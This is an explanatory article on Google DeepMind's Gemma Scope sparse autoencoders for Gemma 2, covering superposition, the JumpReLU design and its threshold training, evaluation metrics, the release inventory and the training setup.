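# Gemma Scope: Google DeepMind's open sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models

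## Sparse autoencoders, and why researchers wanted an open set in 2024

Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break a language model's internal signals into parts that people may be able to understand. Google DeepMind trained them on Gemma 2, its family of openly downloadable language models, and released them on 31 July 2024. A larger collection for the Gemma 3 models followed in December 2025, although the same team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority earlier that year. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

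### Activations and where to find them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model changes the list. An activation vector is the list for one token at one point in the model. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, the vector passed between layers has 768 entries.

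Picture a ledger with one page per token. Each page carries a running total, and every layer adds two entries to it. The attention sublayer computes its entry partly from the pages of earlier tokens, so this is how information moves along the text. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) computes its entry from the one page alone. The running total is the residual stream. In symbols, for one token and one layer:

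$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which every layer receives what earlier layers computed.

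The SAEs in Gemma Scope work at three sites in a layer: the attention sublayer, the MLP sublayer, and the running total after both have added their outputs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, the release's technical report, 2024) took the attention activations just before the final linear step, which combines the sublayer's parallel units (its "heads") into a single output.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

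According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), researchers at first hoped that a model's features would line up with its individual neurons. A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, and a neuron is a single entry of the activation vector inside an MLP. Features and neurons mostly did not line up. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

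There is even less reason to look at the entries of the residual stream one by one. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to study neurons individually, but the residual stream only accumulates sums. One could rotate all its axes and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with some overlap between directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had only two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were nearly always present, it represented only the two most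 important, at right angles. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition is more promising in large models than the pentagon example suggests. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference stays low if few features are active at once. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that will use the concept of relativity when it answers a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs when it writes about omelettes, but probably won't use relativity when it writes about omelettes. *Towards a mathematical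 theory of superposition* (2026) summarises these conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

If this is right, an activation vector is a sparse sum of meaningful directions, with only a few from a very large set present, each multiplied by a strength. Reading the vector requires knowing the set and which of its directions are present.

The superposition explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks but said it was very unclear what to generalise to real ones. Four years later, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues also found that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the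 model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. The model does better with a polysemantic neuron, even with no crowding of directions. So a polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of underlying directions that each represent one feature.

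### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover the stock of directions from activations alone. In the form that Lieberum and colleagues give, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with n entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has M rows, each of which produces one score for $x$, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts those scores up or down. The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. The result $f(x)$ is therefore a list of M numbers, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has M columns, $d_1$ to $d_M$, and these columns are the dictionary of learned directions. The decoder adds up the active columns in proportion to their scores, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the total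 $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The same thing written as a sum is perhaps easier to read:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

M, the width of the SAE, is much larger than n. One early set for GPT-2 small expands 768 entries into about 25,000. Lieberum and colleagues call each learned direction a latent and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly has. Earlier papers mostly use "feature" for both, which obscures the dispute over whether latents match those concepts.

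Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on activity in $f(x)$, with a coefficient that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Bricken and colleagues used the simplest version, in which $\sigma$ was a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty was the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). This penalty pushes every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest scores on each token, a method called TopK. Gemma Scope uses a third option, JumpReLU, which sets every score below a learned threshold to zero.

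Researchers do not tell the SAE which concepts to look for. The training objective covers only accuracy and sparsity, and Google DeepMind says researchers hope that the best way to satisfy both is to find the model's real features. After training, researchers work out what a latent might mean by collecting passages on which it fires and looking for a pattern. One latent in the announcement fires on idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

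### Measuring an SAE

Three numbers come up constantly. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

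The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Measuring delta loss requires running the language model. The researcher replaces the true activation with $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one.

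A good FVU does not guarantee a low delta loss, because FVU counts all errors of the same size alike and the language model does not. An error may fall in a direction that later layers ignore, or in a small component that decides whether the next word is "not". Where the SAE sits matters as well. Lieberum and colleagues found FVU roughly comparable across their three sites, yet delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Their conjecture follows from the ledger. Suppose an MLP's entry is a tenth as long as the running total it joins. Ignoring averages, an FVU of 0.2 on that entry leaves a squared error of 0.2 per cent of the total's squared length, while an FVU of 0.2 on the running total leaves 20 per cent, and everything downstream has to work with it. (The tenth is an invented figure, but a single sublayer's output is typically a small fraction of the stream.)

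Delta loss also needs a baseline. Several earlier papers reported the share of loss "recovered" relative to a model with its activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. An SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent on this measure. Comparing the loss with that of models trained with less compute is much more informative. With the same SAE spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss expected of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

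Even perfect scores on L0 and fidelity would not show that an SAE is good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything with one latent at a time, yet reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality and not found one, and in 2024 Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to measure it.

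One partial answer is to score how interpretable the latents are. In automated interpretability scoring, one language model writes an explanation of a latent from examples, a model uses that explanation to predict where the latent fires, and the score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activations. These scores can be too high. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scored well because the measure gave too little weight to false positives. They expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grew larger and their latents became more specific.

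### Probes, steering and transcoders

Much of the later argument about SAEs compares them with two simpler techniques, linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone. It needs labels and finds only the property the researcher chose, but it takes little compute. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. The direction can come from a decoder column of an SAE, or simply from the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts.

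Transcoders are close relatives of SAEs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained sparse networks to predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. With SAEs before and after an MLP, a researcher can learn that a latent for Polish surnames helped to activate a later latent on one sentence, but can't easily learn whether English surnames would have done so on another. With transcoders, the influence of an earlier latent on a later one (along the direct path through the residual stream) is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights and is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

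### The position in mid-2024

Open SAEs already existed for small models. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists five SAE releases for GPT-2 small between February and July 2024, including some from the independent researcher Joseph Bloom, Apollo Research and OpenAI. Bloom's first set had 12 residual-stream SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* added open SAEs for the attention outputs of every layer. A researcher with modest means could therefore study all of GPT-2 small. But it is a weak model, and many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers do not appear in it.

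In work on larger models, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Some latents responded to abstract concepts such as deception and security flaws in code. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

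These results suggested that the method could work on large models, but outsiders could make little use of the findings. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were both proprietary. OpenAI published its code, its GPT-2 small autoencoders and a viewer for the GPT-4 latents, but nobody outside the company could run GPT-4 and splice an SAE into it. Both teams also worked on the residual stream at only one layer, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Tracing a circuit, the chain of steps by which a model gets from a prompt to an answer, requires dictionaries at many points along the way.

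Most academic groups could not afford to train such a set. The compute for one SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and a full set needs a separate SAE for each layer and site. The smallest model in the release has 26 layers and three sites per layer, so it needs 78 SAEs at a single width and sparsity level. Lieberum and colleagues gave this expense as the reason research outside industry had stayed limited, and said probing and steering vectors had never posed the same obstacle. A company could pay for the training once and release the SAEs for free.

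DeepMind had ambitious hopes for this work. Lieberum and colleagues wanted it to help detect and fix hallucinations (confident false statements), explain and debug unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents. In its announcement, DeepMind also listed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Deception is the clearest example of why finding a relevant latent is not enough for an application. Templeton and colleagues had found latents related to lying, but they cautioned against reading much into their existence, since a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone.

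In the same introduction, Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique" and said that researchers would have to validate the approach, work out how to measure it and learn to train SAEs efficiently before any of those uses became possible. Their list of open problems includes whether SAEs find the true concepts in a model and whether they improve performance on real tasks compared with fair baselines.

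## The JumpReLU autoencoder, July 2024

All the SAEs in Gemma Scope use the JumpReLU design, which DeepMind's interpretability team described shortly before the release. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two other recent designs on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The original SAE design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty, makes active latents look weaker than they are, and all three newer designs try to correct this.

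### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that lies exactly along that direction with strength $a$. The SAE could reconstruct it perfectly by giving the latent the value $f = a$. But training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE outputs one half. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to explain what they call shrinkage. The SAE gains no sparsity in return, since the latent is active whether its value is 1 or one half.

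An L0 penalty instead adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strong its activation. The best choice is then $f = a$ if $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise, so the latent is either off or at full strength. Researchers had used the L1 penalty because a count of active latents has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

Shrinkage is easy to measure in trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much scaling up an SAE's reconstructions would minimize the error. ReLU SAEs needed scaling up, and they needed more of it as the L1 penalty increased. Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active on each token and searched for better activation strengths. These were higher on average than the original strengths for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

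Correcting the strengths after training fixes only part of the problem. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also took a finished ReLU SAE, froze its directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the ReLU SAE and their Gated SAE, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions. Those directions make up the dictionary that researchers want to study.

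A ReLU has a related weakness even without the penalty. Suppose a latent's score is about 1 when its concept is present and varies between −0.3 and 0.3 when it is absent. The ReLU passes the positive half of that noise, so the latent activates on many tokens where it should be zero. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.3 removes the noise but also reduces every true activation from about 1 to about 0.7. The SAE therefore needs separate settings for whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates.

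### Three ways to separate detection from strength

The Gated SAE, from April 2024, runs two calculations for each latent. One is a gate that decides whether the latent is on, and the other estimates its strength:

$$f(x) = H(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)) \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x))$$

Here $H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each $\pi$ is a list of pre-activations, the encoder's scores before any cut-off. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls down the strengths. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity. Because a Gated SAE takes up to 50 per cent more compute to train, they made the comparison fair by giving the ReLU SAEs 50 per cent more latents.

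TopK enforces sparsity by keeping only the K largest scores, at full strength, so it needs no penalty. This gives direct control over L0, but every token gets the same number of latents, whether it needs three or a hundred. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

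$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

JumpReLU sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below its latent's threshold and leaves it unchanged if it is above. For example, if a token's three pre-activations are (0.05, 0.4, 1.2) and the thresholds are (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), JumpReLU returns (0, 0, 1.2), with one latent active. An ordinary ReLU returns all three numbers because they are all positive. TopK with K = 2 returns (0, 0.4, 1.2), and it would still keep two latents if the middle pre-activation were 0.06.

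The Gated SAE is closer to JumpReLU than it looks, because its gate opens exactly when the strength score passes a certain level. To save parameters, the gate and strength calculations share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so their scores rise and fall together. The team's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, accordingly presented the new design as "Gated SAEs++".

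The activation function also predated DeepMind's work. The name JumpReLU dates from 2019, and Gao and colleagues had tested ProLU, an SAE by Glen Taggart with essentially the same function, and found it less faithful than Gated or TopK SAEs. DeepMind's team added a better way to train the threshold and replaced the L1 penalty with a direct L0 penalty.

### Training a threshold that has no slope

The full loss for a JumpReLU SAE is

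$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

The sum counts the active latents. In the example above, the second latent has a score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.51 or 0.45 changes neither the reconstruction nor the count, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses 0.4, where it jumps. Gradient descent moves each parameter according to the slope of the loss, and the slope here is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradients would never move the thresholds.

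The way out is to consider the average loss over all tokens. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens whose scores lie just above it, and the average changes smoothly as that happens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

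The term with $I_i$ is the reconstruction accuracy lost when the latent switches off on a borderline token. We subtract $\lambda$, the penalty saved, from it. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the borderline. Training lowers the threshold if the accuracy lost is greater than $\lambda$ and raises it if it is less. In the one-latent case from earlier, $I_i$ is $\theta^2$ (counting a latent exactly at its threshold as half on), so the threshold settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda$, the same cut-off as in the L0 calculation. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalises this kind of calculation, linking ReLU to an L1 penalty and both JumpReLU and TopK to L0, and gives this link as the reason JumpReLU and TopK do better.

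No batch is likely to contain a token exactly at the threshold, so the slope has to come from tokens nearby. With a batch of N tokens, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$K$ is a kernel, a function that sets how much each token counts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangle, which gives a token full weight if its score lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and none otherwise. They set the rectangle's width $\varepsilon$, called the bandwidth, to 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. For a threshold of 0.5, only scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005 count. Triangular and Gaussian kernels gave similar results.

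The training code implements this with a straight-through estimator, which uses the true step function to compute the SAE's output but substitutes an invented slope when computing gradients. With the rectangular kernel, the invented slopes are zero outside the narrow window around the threshold. Inside it, the step function gets a slope of $-1/\varepsilon$ with respect to the threshold, and the JumpReLU gets $-\theta/\varepsilon$. For a threshold of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.001, those are −1,000 and −500. Averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the estimate above, which is a standard statistical estimate of the true slope of the average loss. The L0 penalty produces gradients only for the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder are trained purely for reconstruction.

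The choice of bandwidth is a compromise between noise and bias. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a latent's score is positive on one token in a thousand and spreads evenly between 0 and 1. About one token in a million then falls inside the window, or one every 250 batches at the team's batch size of 4,096. An even narrower window makes the estimates very noisy, and Lieberum and colleagues report that the thresholds then fail to train at all and the SAE does not become sparse. A window that is too wide includes tokens far from the borderline, for which the trade-off between accuracy and penalty may be quite different. The estimates are then steadier but biased, and the SAE ends up sparse but less faithful than it could be. A reader of the team's announcement suggested reducing the noise by carrying the estimate over from recent batches.

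The same method works with other step-like losses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the penalty with $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target, and got SAEs close to their targets at similar fidelity. This controls L0 less tightly than TopK, which fixes it by construction. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of an SAE with a target of 256, the SAE's L0 fell as low as 122.

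### Reconstruction on Gemma 2 9B

To compare the designs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on the base model's residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. They trained SAEs at a range of sparsity levels, each on 8 billion tokens, and measured delta loss and L0 on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The TopK SAEs had the benefit of an auxiliary loss that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive, and the team tried the Gated SAEs with both their original loss and an improved one.

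At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated SAEs, and were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. The team plotted the results without giving a single figure for the gap, and called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, because it needs neither the auxiliary task of a Gated SAE nor the partial sort that TopK performs on every token. Few of its latents were dead (firing on fewer than one token in 10 million), whereas the original Gated loss left around 40 per cent dead at layer 20. One drawback was that some latents, under 0.06 per cent of the total, fired on more than a tenth of all tokens. DeepMind later added a penalty in Gemma Scope 2 to address this.

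Some of the advantage over plain ReLU SAEs may come from the cut-off alone. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applying a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. *Jumping Ahead* does not show how much of the advantage this would recover, because its main comparison includes no ReLU SAEs. It also covers only one language model. The team said preliminary experiments on Pythia, an open family of research models, gave very similar results, but it did not publish them.

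Later work gives some support to the idea of a separate threshold for each latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. JumpReLU performed better at high L0, where its thresholds also varied more between latents, as one would expect if each were moving towards its own best cut-off. In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe on its Transformer Circuits Thread that used techniques from the DeepMind work. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* tested this recipe on a toy model with a known correct L0 and found that it tended to settle near that value. In June 2026, JumpReLU was still the main choice for the set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

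### Whether people can read the latents

A more faithful SAE would be a poor bargain if its latents were harder to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore asked five people to rate latents without knowing which design they came from. For each design, site and layer, the team picked the three SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, which made 81 SAEs in total. Each rater saw one latent from every SAE, with examples of text on which it fired weakly as well as strongly, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it mostly stood for a single thing. The 405 answers had a similar distribution for all three designs. (The team charted the shares and did not state them in figures.)

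This is decent evidence against a large loss of readability, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. Each design received 135 ratings. If about half the answers were "Yes", two designs would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, even if every rating were independent. Five latents per SAE are also far too few to compare one SAE with another. The team's study for the Gated paper used a more sensitive design that matched each Gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same model, layer, site and rater. Over 342 latents, scored 0 for "No", 1 for "Maybe" and 2 for "Yes", the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable to ReLU latents.

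In a second, much larger check for *Jumping Ahead*, the team used Google's language model Gemini Flash to score the interpretability of 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs, again at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each score was the correlation between a latent's predicted and true activations. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two designs. The team again showed the scores only as charts and pooled SAEs with very different sparsity levels, so the small difference in averages is hard to interpret.

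The automated test was also lenient because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, although it could not see the true values when predicting. A high score shows that the explanation fits those passages, but is only weak evidence that it fits other text. As a control, the team tested an SAE with random weights on the residual stream at layer 20. It scored markedly worse than the trained SAEs but clearly above zero, so even random directions can appear somewhat interpretable on this test.

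Neither study tested whether a latent affects the model's computation in the way its description suggests. A latent could fire specifically on legal language, for example, without affecting what the model writes next. In a further measurement, the team weighted each active latent by its influence on the model's score for the correct next token. As L0 rose, this influence spread more evenly across the active latents, most of all in TopK SAEs, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned against reading this as a sign of quality. They also said it was unclear how well either interpretability measure tracked usefulness in practice, and called for comparisons on tasks such as analysing circuits and controlling a model's behaviour.

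## What the 2024 release contains and what it took to train

Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer and all three sites of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 27B model and the 9B chat model, it has only residual-stream SAEs, at three layers each. The table below gives the inventory that Lieberum and colleagues published. Layer numbers start at 0, and widths are powers of two, from 16,384 (16K) to 1,048,576 (1M).

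| Gemma 2 model | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | Training tokens | SAEs at one sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16K | every layer | every layer | every layer | 4 billion | 78 |
| | 65K | every layer | every layer | every layer | 8 billion | 78 |
| | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | none | none | layer 12 | 8 billion | 4 |
| | 1M | none | none | layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion | 3 |
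| 9B base (42 layers) | 16K | every layer | every layer | every layer | 4 billion | 126 |
| | 131K | every layer | every layer | every layer | 8 billion | 126 |
| | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | none | none | layer 20 | 8 billion | 4 |
| | 1M | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion | 3 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 131K | none | none | layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion | 3 |
| 9B chat (42 layers) | 16K | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion | 3 |
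| | 131K | none | none | layers 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the others. Its total of 431 is consistent with the "more than 400" SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues report for the main release. Where the team chose three layers, they are about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model.

Gemma Scope includes SAEs of many widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model so that researchers can study feature splitting, in which one latent of a narrow SAE reappears as several more specialised latents in a wider one. The SAEs from 16K to 524K share the same set of sparsity coefficients, so a researcher can hold the coefficient fixed and vary the width. However, the 16K SAEs trained on half as many tokens as the others in this range, so width is not the only difference. The 1M SAEs used different coefficients.

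### How 400 SAEs become 2,000

Each of the 431 entries covers several SAEs, which the team trained separately with different sparsity coefficients. For example, the Hugging Face repository for the 9B base model's residual stream, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, has six SAEs of width 131K at layer 36, with average L0 values of 10, 17, 30, 51, 93 and 180. The same repository has at least eight SAEs at layer 20, with L0 from 11 to 276, and *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* has six at layer 22 of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues count over 2,000 SAEs in total, or nearly five per entry.

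Nobody knows the right L0 in advance, so it makes sense to offer SAEs with a range of values. An SAE with 10 active latents per token gives a description short enough to read, but it leaves out more of the activation than one with a higher L0. For people who don't want to choose, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* recommends a "canonical" SAE at each layer and width, the one with L0 closest to 100. By that rule, the canonical SAE at layer 36 of the 9B model would be the one with an L0 of 93.

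Counting the files would not give an exact number of SAEs. Google says on the same page that some SAEs appear twice and that there are small labelling issues. It later removed SAEs from the 9B repository that the team had trained with a different learning rate from the rest, and added the missing sparsity coefficients.

### Why 30 million latents are not 30 million concepts

Lieberum and colleagues also report more than 30 million learned features. Multiplying each width in the table by its number of SAEs gives about 34 million latents, so the published figure evidently includes only one sparsity setting for each SAE. Including every setting would give roughly 150 million.

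Neither number is a count of concepts, because many of the features probably overlap, as Lieberum and colleagues noted in the announcement. In the table, layer 20 of the 9B model has seven SAEs of different widths, all describing the same activations. If the model represents French text there, all seven may have a latent for it, and the wider ones may have several. The residual stream also carries information forward, so a direction written at layer 10 may still be present at layers 11 and 12, where two more SAEs can find it again. Lieberum and colleagues' list of open problems includes whether latents can be matched across neighbouring layers. The 2B model will also have its own latents for French, and some latents may not correspond to any concept the model uses.

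### Licence and transcoders

The SAE weights have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone can copy, adapt and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 has its own custom licence, so a researcher who inserts an SAE into the model has to accept both.

The release includes one suite of transcoders, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, for the MLP sublayers of the 2B base model. Anyone who wants to trace circuits through the 9B model's MLPs with transcoders therefore has to train them from scratch. Lieberum and colleagues trained the 2B transcoders in nearly the same way as the MLP SAEs, with small changes because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector. At equal L0, the transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than the MLP SAEs did.

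### Collecting and preparing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations recorded while Gemma 2 processed text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. They left out the markers for the start and end of a text and the padding between texts. An SAE trained on 8 billion tokens used a thousandth as many as the 9B model, which trained on 8 trillion according to the models' technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). A concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in the SAE's training data and perhaps 80,000 times in the model's.

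The team trained the chat model's SAEs on the same documents rather than on conversations, wrapping each document in the markers that Gemma's chat format puts around a user's message. They left out the activations at the opening markers because these are much larger than the others and identical for every document.

The length of the activation vector depends on the site. *Gemma 2* gives the width of the residual stream as 2,304 numbers for the 2B model, 3,584 for the 9B and 4,608 for the 27B. An MLP output has the same length. Lieberum and colleagues recorded it after the sublayer's final normalisation step, so it is exactly the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. They recorded attention at an earlier point in its sublayer, by joining the outputs of all the heads end to end. In the 9B model, 16 heads of 256 numbers each give a vector of 4,096. A latent from an attention SAE is therefore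 not a direction in the residual stream, and it has to be passed through the rest of the attention sublayer before it can be compared with a residual-stream latent.

Lieberum and colleagues then shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, enough for some 240 batches. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to share a subject, and an unshuffled batch of 4,096 might cover only a handful of documents. In a post on the engineering problems of interpretability, Anthropic says that an SAE can learn spurious patterns from the order of its data, and that shuffling became difficult once the activations no longer fitted in memory. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but did not check systematically.

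The team then divided all activations at a given site by one fixed number, chosen to make their average squared length 1. Raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If activations at one layer are 100 times as long as at another, the squared error is 10,000 times as large, and a sparsity coefficient that works at one layer is useless at the other. Scaling makes coefficients roughly comparable across layers and sites. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a coefficient of 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50. With that coefficient, a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06 per cent of the average squared length. Tokens with unusually long activations still have them after scaling, because every token at a site shares the same divisor.

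### The training run

Each latent's decoder vector starts as a random vector of length 1, and its encoder row starts as a copy of that vector. The latent's initial score is therefore how far the activation extends in that direction. Training can then change the two vectors separately. All thresholds start at 0.001 and all biases at zero.

Lieberum and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for every SAE:

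| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, with β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸ |
| Batch size | 4,096 activations |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵, rising from a tenth of that over the first 1,000 steps |
| Sparsity coefficient | rises in a straight line from 0 to its full value over the first 10,000 steps |
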